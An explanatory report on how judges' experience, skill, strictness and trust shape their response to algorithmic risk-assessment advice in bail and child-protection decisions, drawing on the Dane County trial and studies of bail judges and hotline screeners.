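# How judges' experience, attitudes, workload and training shape their response to algorithmic advice

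## Algorithmic advice in court and the ways judges can respond

Algorithmic advice in court is any score, recommendation or text that a computer system gives to a judge who remains free to decide otherwise. Most research on it comes from the United States, where judges receive it when deciding on pretrial release and sentencing. Supporters hope it will make decisions more accurate and consistent, while critics fear it will perpetuate existing biases. Its effect on defendants depends on how judges respond to it, and their responses vary. Experience, politics, trust in the tool, workload and training may all explain the variation.

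### What the judge receives

The most common form of advice is a risk assessment, a tool that estimates from recorded facts how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. A typical example is the Public Safety Assessment, which the foundation Arnold Ventures created in 2013 from 1.5 million case records, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a project that supports courts using the tool. Only about half of the records were usable, because the rest had incomplete data or involved defendants who had stayed in jail and so could not miss court.

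The tool assigns whole-number points to nine factors, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020): age at arrest, a violent current offence, a charge already pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It converts the point totals into separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A pending charge counts towards all three results, while a missed court date from more than two years ago counts towards only one. Race and gender are not among the factors.

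These scores predict risk but don't specify what to do about it. A recommendation turns the predicted risk into a suggested decision. In the Public Safety Assessment, a separate set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, produces the recommendation. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction can write its own framework to fit its laws, resources and policies. Two defendants with identical scores may therefore get different recommendations in different counties. A judge who rejects a recommendation may think the risk estimate is wrong, or may accept the estimate and disagree with the county about how much risk to tolerate.

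By 2020 dozens of American jurisdictions, including three whole states, had adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Counties still check it against their own records, as in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025). Courts use other tools at other stages of a case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, names COMPAS, a commercial product, as the other prominent American example, and lists the Level of Service-Revised among the tools most widely used by courts and probation services worldwide. Most of these instruments use older statistical methods. The review found only one working machine-learning system, which Pennsylvania's parole board used.

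Generative AI assistants, which write answers in ordinary language, provide a newer kind of advice. Courts use AI, or are considering it, for tasks such as summarising documents, finding legal sources and assembling drafts, and judges in Pakistan have taken part in a trial of an assistant. The effects of this advice are harder to measure than those of risk scores, because researchers can check whether a defendant returned to court but have no comparable test of whether an opinion is legally correct. This is one reason why most of the evidence about judges and algorithms concerns risk scores.

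### Following, overriding, shifting and ignoring

A judge who receives a recommendation can follow it, override it, shift part of the way towards it or ignore it. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. It is lenient if the judge releases someone for whom the tool advised bail, and harsh if the judge sets bail for someone the tool advised releasing.

Court records show whether a judge's decision matches the algorithm's advice, but this is a poor guide to whether the advice influenced the decision. A judge who receives a recommendation to release a defendant may have intended to do so anyway. The relevant measure is responsiveness, which is how much the advice changes the decision.

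Judges can also use one part of the advice and discard another. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who reviewed bail later in a case could consult a printout of the Public Safety Assessment, but few did. Greiner and colleagues spoke to one who did, Judge Nicholas McNamara. He looked at the two six-point scores and at the record of missed court dates and arrests behind them. He paid little attention to the violence flag, because he did not know how the tool calculated it, and little to the recommendation.

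When the decision is a number, such as a sentence length, psychologists measure the shift as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge intends to impose a 24-month sentence, sees a recommendation of 12 months and settles on 20. The judge has moved 4 of a possible 12 months toward the advice, so the weight is 0.33. A weight of 0 means the judge did not move, 1 means the judge adopted the advice in full, and a negative weight means the judge moved away from it. If the advice equals the judge's first intention, the formula divides by zero and cannot measure the advice's influence. The same difficulty arises when a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant they would have released anyway.

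In a laboratory, researchers can ask participants for a sentence before and after showing them the advice. In court, nobody records what the judge intended before seeing the advice, so field researchers compare cases in which the judge saw advice with similar cases in which the judge did not. Release decisions also give judges less room than sentencing does to move partway toward the advice, except by changing the amount of bail or the conditions of release.

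Algorithm aversion and automation bias are two ways judges can give algorithmic advice the wrong weight. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. A low weight does not prove aversion, since some judges discount everybody's advice and others have information the tool does not use. To detect aversion, researchers have to compare how judges respond to the same advice when it is labelled as human and when it is labelled as machine. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. A high weight is little proof of this bias, because the advice may be good and the judge may have checked it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk assessments. In one study they cite, the influence of the recommendations fell over time.

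### Recorded facts, private information and noise

How much weight a judge should give the advice depends on what information the judge has that the tool lacks. *Man and Machine* uses X for the recorded facts (age, charges and criminal history), which both the tool and the judge can use. The judge also has private information, U, which the data do not capture, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also exposed to noise, ε, which consists of striking cues that reveal little or nothing about risk and influences such as fatigue. The tool's prediction is therefore a function of the recorded facts alone, f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε).

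A judge's override improves on the tool's advice when it is based on good private information and makes the decision worse when it is based on noise. Court records do not show which was the case. One judge may set bail for a defendant with a low risk score because of a credible sign of gang membership, and another because the defendant seemed sullen, but both files will show a harsh override.

What counts as private information, rather than recorded fact, depends on the tool. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment wanted to avoid interviewing defendants, which is expensive and legally awkward, so the tool does not consider jobs, families or length of residence. In Dane County the defence lawyer often told the court about these things, so they count as private information that the judge had and the tool did not use. A comparison of bail judges with an algorithm suggests that some judges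 use such information well and others badly.

Prediction is also only part of the decision. A judge may care about deterrence or retribution, and two judges who agree on the risk may disagree about how much risk justifies detention. A judge's characteristics can affect the decision at several points. Long experience might teach a judge which private information deserves attention, and a heavy caseload might add noise. Political views might change how much risk a judge will accept without changing the prediction.

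Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the framework to separate three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the next. On the first, they cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The tools predict better than chance, but their accuracy leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to disagree.

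### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on the third question comes from Dane County, which ran the first randomised trial of a risk assessment in a working court from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case. The commissioner, the judicial officer who holds the first hearing after an arrest, received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them if the case number ended in an even digit, and decided without the printout if it ended in an odd one. In both groups the commissioner also read a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The commissioner chose mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return.

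The main published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the first twelve months. According to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen its advice. Accounts of the analyses commonly misreport this figure as the rate at which the judge followed the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give it for the cases with a printout, and the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reported that the judge went against the recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases.

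| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The effect of the advice is the gap between the columns, 5.6 percentage points. Without the printout, the judge and the algorithm would have disagreed in about 30% of cases, so the printout removed a little under a fifth of the disagreement. For yes-or-no decisions, this is roughly comparable to a weight of advice of 0.19.

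Decisions shifted in both directions. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the share of defendants who got it rose from 43% without the printout to 52% with it, and where it recommended a signature bond, the share who got cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These shifts almost cancelled out, leaving the overall cash bail rate at 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it, so looking only at the total would make it seem that the commissioner had ignored the tool.

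The trial also measured errors, since agreeing with the tool does not make a decision correct. Errors are hard to count because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random allocation partly solves this. The two groups start out equally risky, so any rise in the number of people who received a signature bond and were not arrested again must mean an equal fall in needless cash bail. Using this logic, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in the overall error rate, in needless cash bail or in signature bonds that ended in a new arrest. The tool on its own would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. So would Llama 3, a 2024 language model that the researchers asked for recommendations on the same cases, though it is far behind the models of 2026.

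The results for the full thirty months are similar. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrest, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% without it. New arrest rates were almost identical, at 28% and 27%, and neither missed court dates nor days in jail changed significantly. The likely explanations are that the tool sorted defendants poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred hardly anyone. The researchers estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even a commissioner who took every recommendation could not have changed outcomes much, and the null result on outcomes is weak evidence of how judges treat advice.

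The comparison may also understate the tool's influence, because the same bench decided cases with and without the printout and could have carried lessons from one set to the other. Imai and colleagues tested whether the printouts at one hearing date affected decisions at the next and found no evidence that they did, but their test could reliably detect only large effects.

Studies elsewhere have found similarly modest average effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found lower odds of incarceration after courts or other agencies introduced risk assessments (odds ratio 0.63). More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment with members of the public rather than judges, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.

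All of these are averages, and the Dane County average cannot be broken down by judge. Most likely a very small group shared the work and the analyses treat it as one decision-maker. The Harvard Gazette wrote of hearings held by "a single judge", and Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge" in both groups. But the county's reports refer to commissioners in the plural. Greiner and colleagues corresponded with one, Jason Hanson, and the local news site Madison365 described another, Brian Asmus, deciding a case with the tool during the pilot. The 1,891 cases also fall on 274 hearing dates, which is a lot for one person in a year.

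The trial has many cases, but one commissioner, or even four, is too few for comparing experienced with inexperienced judges, or trusting with sceptical ones. Disagreement could fall by a fifth because every commissioner moved a little, or because one moved a lot and the others not at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review mainly covers work from 2010 to 2025, also found that researchers across the field know little about how or why judges differ in their responses to algorithmic advice.

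## How strictness, skill and trust lead judges to override

In a court with many judges, the easiest number to compare is how often each one overrides the tool. Readers can learn little about a judge from that rate alone, because strictness, skill and trust in the tool can all affect it.

### Where overrides come from

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, set out a simple model of a bail judge. The judge first forms a perceived risk for each defendant, using the tool's score, its recommendation, the recorded facts X and the private information U. The judge then compares that risk with a personal threshold, τ:

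release if perceived risk ≤ τ

The threshold represents strictness, and a stricter judge has a lower one. Trust affects the perceived risk, since judges can give the score more or less weight when they assess risk.

Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk at 30%, while the judge's own reading of the file suggests 10%. A judge who weighs the two equally perceives a risk of 20%, and one who gives the tool nine-tenths of the weight perceives 28%. If both have a detention threshold of 25%, the first releases the defendant and the second orders detention. A third judge, who weighs the two equally but has a threshold of 15%, also orders detention. The second and third judges' decisions look the same on file, though one came from trust in the tool and the other from strictness.

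A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without changing how risky the judge thinks the defendant is. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much judges stand to lose from certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool had advised it. A judge who follows the advice for this reason may have no higher opinion of the tool than a colleague who overrides it.

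Judges also apply different rules to similar cases, whatever a tool advises. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decided bail in more than 22,000 cases between 2020 and 2025. The same magistrate ruled alike on similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. If a county gave all 21 the same tool, their override rates would differ even if they all ignored it.

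### Measuring skill at the same release rate

To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Two quantities describe the judge. R is the share of defendants the judge releases, and M is the misconduct rate, meaning the share of those released who miss court or face a new arrest before the case ends. The researchers then imagine releasing defendants in order of the tool's score, starting with the lowest, until they reach the same share R. The misconduct rate in that imagined group is M_tool(R), and the measure of skill is the difference:

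skill gap = M − M_tool(R)

A negative gap means that the judge did better than the tool, and a positive gap means that the judge did worse.

Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate removes the effect of the judge's strictness. Each defendant has a position from 0 (safest) to 1 (riskiest) in the judge's ranking by perceived risk, and another in the tool's ranking by score. A judge who releases 80% of defendants releases everyone at or below 0.80 in the judge's own ranking, and the tool, at the same rate, would release everyone at or below 0.80 in its ranking. The misconduct rates can therefore differ only if the rankings do. If a judge agrees with the tool's ranking but prefers a different cut-off, the gap in misconduct rates is zero, however many of the tool's recommendations the judge rejects.

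The override rate provides little information, as an invented example shows. A tool assesses 100 defendants. It recommends releasing 80, of whom 8 would commit misconduct, and detaining 20, of whom 8 would commit misconduct if released. Three judges each override the tool 20 times.

Judge A detains 10 people the tool advised releasing, 5 of whom would have committed misconduct, and releases 10 it advised detaining, 1 of whom commits misconduct. Judge B overrides the tool the same number of times in each direction, but none of the 10 people detained would have committed misconduct, and 4 of the 10 released do. Judge C agrees with the tool's ranking but is stricter, and detains the riskiest 20 of the 80, including 4 who would have committed misconduct.

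| | Tool's advice | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Defendants released | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Misconduct among them | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Misconduct rate | 10% | 5% | 15% | 6.7% |
| Tool's rate at the same release rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Skill gap, in percentage points | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 |

Judges A and B override the tool equally often and release the same share of people, but their skill is opposite. Judge C's misconduct rate is lower than the tool's 10%, but anyone could have matched that rate by following the tool's ranking and releasing only 60 people.

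Overriding at random also increases misconduct, because it releases people the tool ranked as risky in place of people it ranked as safe. Someone who drew lots to pick 10 people from each group would, on average, detain 1 person who would have committed misconduct if released, and release 4 who would commit misconduct. That makes 11 cases among the 80 people released, or 13.8%.

The study's measure of skill partly reflects trust, because it describes decisions judges made after seeing the advice. A perceptive judge who ignores a good score can end up with a worse gap than a mediocre judge who relies on it. The measure also depends on the tool, so a judge of ordinary ability might look skilled next to a weak tool, such as Dane County's, and unskilled next to a better one.

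### The missing outcomes of detained defendants

A court can count how many of the defendants a judge released later committed misconduct, but it cannot do this for everyone the tool would have released, because the judge detained some of them. The Dane County researchers faced the same gap in the records.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. This works only if judges have no useful private information, which is the point in question. If judges can tell which of two people with the same score is more dangerous, the people they detain are riskier than the people they release, and the assumption makes the tool look better than it is. Another way is to calculate the extremes, assuming first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct and then that all of them would have. When Angelova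 and colleagues did this, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Quasi-random assignment of cases narrows the range. The court in the study sits around the clock every day, and about 60 judges rotate through its shifts, so the judge a defendant gets depends mostly on the time of arrest. Judges working comparable shifts should see the same mix of defendants. The researchers checked 21 defendant characteristics and found no sign that lenient and strict judges received different cases.

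If one judge released every defendant with a score below some cut-off, no outcomes would be missing for that group. Since all the judges draw on the same pool of defendants, the group's misconduct rate would also be the rate for everyone below the cut-off, whoever heard their case. No judge is consistently that lenient, but many come close. For each cut-off, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then fitted a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

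The line reaches 14.7% for all defendants, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the judges had released everyone. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move an estimate, is 1.0 percentage points, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors. For the 69% of defendants the tool scored as safest, the estimate is 11.5%. The researchers repeated the procedure at nine cut-offs and joined the results into a curve, which estimates the tool's misconduct rate at any release rate the judges chose. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) had earlier used quasi-random assignment in a similar way to estimate average misconduct risk by race in New York City.

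The method assumes that the line can safely be extended to 100%, which is easier to accept when many judges already release nearly everyone below a cut-off. It also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law requires in this court. At sentencing, judges may also weigh punishment and deterrence, so a high rate of reoffending among people who avoided prison would not show that the judge had predicted badly.

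### Results for 62 bail judges

The study covers a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States, which introduced its own risk assessment in the mid-2000s. The data include 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 and 62 judges, each with at least 100 cases. Like the Public Safety Assessment, the tool gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrest and release for all others, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person. The judges usually made up their minds from a printed report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and defendants joined by video.

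The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it advised detaining and detained 12% of those it advised releasing. Harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones, 3,784 to 3,142, because the tool advised release in more than four-fifths of cases.

Even these counts depend partly on whether defendants can pay bail. The study treats defendants as released if they left jail at any point before the case ended, and 82% of those released against the tool's advice had paid bail. If a judge sets bail for someone the tool advised detaining, the case counts as a lenient override if the defendant can pay and as agreement with the tool if not.

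The judges did pay attention to the tool. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation changes from release to detention. The printed score also rises from 5 to 6 there, so the drop may reflect the higher score as well as the recommendation.

At the same release rates, misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's (standard error 0.5), an increase of about 15%. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The abstract of their 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same split, and the more detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

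The 90% is an estimate from a statistical model, since nobody can say for certain whether each judge did worse than the tool. In the raw data, 76% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool, but some judges heard so few cases that their rates could be high or low by chance. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that judges' true skill follows a bell curve, which raised the share to 90% (standard error 6.1). The finding that most judges did worse than the tool held in alternative versions of the analysis, which varied the definition of misconduct, the group of defendants and the method of extrapolation. The share in those versions ranged from 74% to 98%.

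The researchers also make a more striking but much less secure estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The standard error is 14 points, and the estimate falls to 41% without the adjustment for shifts, to 20% if misconduct means only missing court, and to 14% among defendants charged with felonies. It rises to 92% with a curved line in place of the straight one.

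The study also found that 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total. With 83% of defendants released, about 13 of every 100 people arrested committed misconduct, and with all of them released, about 15 would have.

Two innocent explanations for judges' poor results don't fit the data. Judges who look unskilled might care mainly about violent crime and be good at predicting it, but 91% of judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society. They might also accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally, but judges with smaller racial gaps in release, among defendants of equal risk, tended to be more accurate.

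Differences in skill also lasted over time. The researchers used the earlier half of each judge's cases to predict the later half. A judge whose predicted gap was one point worse went on to have a gap 0.69 points worse (standard error 0.27). This persistence matters for proposals to let only some judges override. However, the link between the two halves is too loose to tell individual judges apart, and the researchers warn that most of their estimates for single judges are too imprecise for that.

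### How the findings compare with New York City

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two studies of bail in New York City that reached related conclusions by other methods. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated its release decisions. Cases went to judges at random there too, and the researchers used what happened when lenient judges released people to estimate what those detained by stricter judges would have done. They found that following the model could cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

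Strictness is different from skill at identifying high-risk people. Strict judges in the study detained extra people from the whole range of predicted risk. If they had simply had a lower threshold, the extra people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

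Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses the same data but makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. He derives a statistical test for decisions that no reasonable preference could explain. If a judge applies one threshold and predicts accurately, the people released should never be riskier than the people detained. When the released members of one group turn out riskier than even the most pessimistic estimate for the detained members of another, the judge must be mispredicting. By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes.

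Rambachan's 20% is compatible with the 90% in the mid-Atlantic study because the two figures count different things. Rambachan's is a minimum that counts only mistakes that strictness cannot explain. Angelova and colleagues count every judge whose average result falls short of a particular tool's, even by a small amount. Rambachan also found that letting the algorithm decide only where judges make systematic mistakes would improve on judges alone. The benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on how society weighs detention against misconduct.

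In both New York studies the algorithm's decisions are simulations, which leave open how a judge would respond to its advice.

### What the better judges did with private information

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. They estimated each judge's probability of doing worse than the tool and labelled a judge low-skill if it was 90% or more. A judge with an 85% chance of doing worse than the tool would therefore count as high-skill. Since 90% is also the average for all 62 judges, "high-skill" roughly means less likely than average to do worse than the tool. As a group, though, the 19 high-skill judges did beat the tool, with a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower (standard error 0.7). The rate for the other 43 was 3.5 points higher than the tool's.

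The two groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. They overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, and their release rates fell by similar amounts where the recommendation changed to detention. Both groups were around 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone with the same score who wasn't.

The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The two imitations had almost identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the tool's. The real high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than their imitation, and the low-skill judges did 2.8 points worse than theirs. Whatever the judges added beyond the recorded facts therefore improved the high-skill group's decisions and worsened the low-skill group's.

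Some of that extra information was on the printed report, which listed details the tool did not use. Among defendants with the same score and record, low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release those with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges were 3 points less likely, although an out-of-state address is a weak sign of risk. High-skill judges reacted more strongly to a violent charge involving an adult victim, which is a useful sign of risk. They were also less likely than low-skill judges to release defendants for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim.

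The groups also attached different conditions to release. Low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely to set monetary bail, which requires guessing what the defendant can afford. High-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or staying away from a victim.

Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for defendants who had nothing to do with the crime fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the rate for high-skill judges barely changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06). Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by under 1 point for white defendants, and misconduct did not fall noticeably.

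The researchers also asked the judges what they considered when deciding whether to impose monetary bail. Among the 28 who replied, the high-skill judges gave more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

These findings suggest but do not establish that the high-skill judges drew on private information, meaning information the tool did not use. Of the 21 defendant characteristics compared, three differed significantly between the groups, when chance alone would produce about one. The tool used none of the three, which fits this explanation. But adding them to the imitation models barely narrowed the gaps between the judges and their imitations, so most of any private information the high-skill judges had remains unidentified. The researchers also sorted the judges by the outcomes of the same cases they analysed. A judge whose released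 defendants happened to behave well could therefore land in the high-skill group, and that luck would look like private information. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because skill persisted from the first half of the cases to the second.

In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues modelled each magistrate's decisions with small sets of rules and found that between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's rulings fitted none of the models that performed well. They read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and traced every one to a mistake in the records, charges in another county that the data left out, or details of the case that the magistrate mentioned but the data did not contain. Private information of this kind may be a good reason to override a tool, and a tool using the same data could not anticipate the override.

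### Which judges were more skilled

If high-skill judges shared a background, a court could predict who would use advice well. To check for shared backgrounds, Angelova and colleagues compared judges from different backgrounds on the share labelled high-skill and on the skill gap, where a positive number means more misconduct than under the tool. Each row below is a separate comparison, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

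| Characteristic of the judge | Difference in share labelled high-skill | Difference in skill gap |
|---|---|---|
| Above-median experience | +0.7 (11.9) | +1.08 (0.81) |
| Male | −9.9 (15.2) | −1.05 (0.96) |
| White | +11.6 (19.2) | −0.32 (1.21) |
| Registered Republican | +21.1 (14.6) | +1.64 (0.92) |
| Law degree | +18.0 (12.4) | −0.99 (0.86) |
| Former prosecutor | +3.0 (20.5) | −0.69 (0.92) |
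| Former police officer | −24.6 (11.8) | +2.54 (0.71) |

A judge's experience, gender, race, party and override rate had no statistically significant link with skill on either measure, and neither did having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor. For some characteristics the two measures even gave opposite results, as one would expect if the differences are mostly noise. Registered Republicans, for example, were more likely than other judges to be labelled high-skill, but their average skill gap was worse.

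The exception is former police officers, who were 24.6 points less likely to be high-skill. The researchers suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering enough alternatives, but did not test this.

The result is less certain than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −48 to −1.6 points, so the true difference could be very large or close to zero. The published figures match a count of 1 high-skill judge among the 10 former officers and 18 among the 52 other judges. If one more former officer had been high-skill, the difference would have shrunk to about 15 points and would no longer have been statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better than the study's method, gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the same counts, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

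Multiple testing adds to the doubt. A test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of finding an effect where none exists, and the probability of at least one such false positive grows with the number of tests. With eight independent predictors and no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.6%. The p-value for former police officers is about 4%, so the result is not statistically significant after the correction.

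The result is stronger for the skill gap itself. Relative to the tool, former officers' misconduct rates were 2.5 points worse than other judges' (interval about 1.1 to 3.9), and this difference remains significant after the correction. The skill gap is also the better measure, because it uses each judge's full result and does not depend on where the researchers drew the line between the groups. In a model with all the characteristics, the difference in the skill gap stayed significant at the ordinary 5% level, but the difference in labels did not. A link between police experience and poor overrides is therefore plausible, but the evidence comes from about ten people in one city.

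### How little 62 judges can reveal

The study has 37,855 cases, but its sample size for comparing judges' characteristics is 62, the number of judges. More cases make each judge's skill estimate more precise, but they do not add experienced judges or former prosecutors to compare.

By a common rule of thumb, a study has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, when the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. For the link between experience and the high-skill label, that is a difference of 33 percentage points. About 31% of all the judges were high-skill, so the share would have had to be roughly 47% among the more experienced half and 14% among the rest. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same reliability would take roughly 700 judges, far more than most courts have.

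The skill-gap comparison is more sensitive, but still not sensitive enough. The study could reliably detect an effect of experience on misconduct only if it was about 2.3 points or larger, which is nearly the judges' entire average shortfall relative to the tool. The interval for experience runs from about −0.5 to +2.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with experienced judges doing considerably worse, but are hard to reconcile with experienced judges doing much better.

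The label comparison for former prosecutors has an interval from −37 to +43 points, so the finding of no significant link rules out very little. It does not show that prosecutors, Republicans or women use the tool as well as their colleagues.

The comparisons also concern skill, and none tests whether more experienced judges, Republicans or former prosecutors override the tool more often or change their decisions less when they see its advice.

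## Experience on the bench

Among the 62 bail judges, experience had no significant link with skill. That result doesn't show whether experienced judges change their decisions less when they see algorithmic advice. There are good reasons to expect either answer, and most of the direct evidence comes from outside the courts.

### What experience might teach

Experience may improve a judge's own reading of a case. Ash and Marangon (2024), in *Judging Disparities*, built this idea into a model of sentencing. The judge starts with a general expectation about people like the defendant and then picks up a signal about this defendant's risk. The signal contains random error, and its precision, ρ, grows with the judge's years of experience. If the general expectation has a precision of 1, the judge should weigh the signal like this:

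weight on own signal = ρ / (1 + ρ)

A new judge with a precision of 1 gives the signal half the weight. A veteran with a precision of 3 gives it three-quarters.

Ash and Marangon's model has no tool in it, but adding one is simple. Treat the tool's prediction as a second signal with precision a, and assume that its errors are unrelated to the judge's. The right weight of advice is then:

weight of advice = a / (1 + ρ + a)

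If the tool has a precision of 1, the new judge should move a third of the way toward its estimate and the veteran a fifth. If both thought the risk was 10% and the tool estimates 30%, the new judge should settle on about 17% and the veteran on 14%. In practice the judge and the tool rely on the same criminal record, so their errors overlap and the advice usually adds less than this.

Experience may also raise confidence more than accuracy. A judge whose precision is still 1 but who believes it is 3 will move only a fifth of the way toward the advice, just as the real expert does, so the weight they give the advice can't be used to tell them apart.

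Bail judges get little feedback that would correct overconfidence. They may hear about a released defendant who is arrested again, but they never find out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Long practice may also make shortcuts habitual, so that judges decide faster but not necessarily more accurately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a simple rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants.

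A third possibility is that experience teaches judges where the tool fails. A judge might learn, for example, that the tool misses convictions in other states, and then discount low scores for defendants who have recently moved. This judge would give the advice less weight in some cases and more in others, so the average weight could rise or fall.

### The child abuse hotline

The closest field test comes from child protection. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child abuse hotline, where call screeners decide whether the county should investigate a report. After the screener enters the details of a call, the tool shows a score from 1 to 20 based on county records on the family, including welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health histories. Screeners can disagree with the score, but when the predicted risk of a child's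 removal from home is 18 or higher, only a supervisor can stop an investigation.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, analysed 28,736 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. They left out referrals in which the law or county rules gave staff no choice. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 after, as junior if they started after it arrived and handled at least 300, and as temporary otherwise.

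| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Share of referrals | 40.7% | 34.1% | 25.2% |
| Average score displayed | 13.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Rise in chance of investigation for each extra point of score (percentage points) | 0.78 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| Rise in chance of investigation when the displayed score was too low (percentage points) | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.0 |

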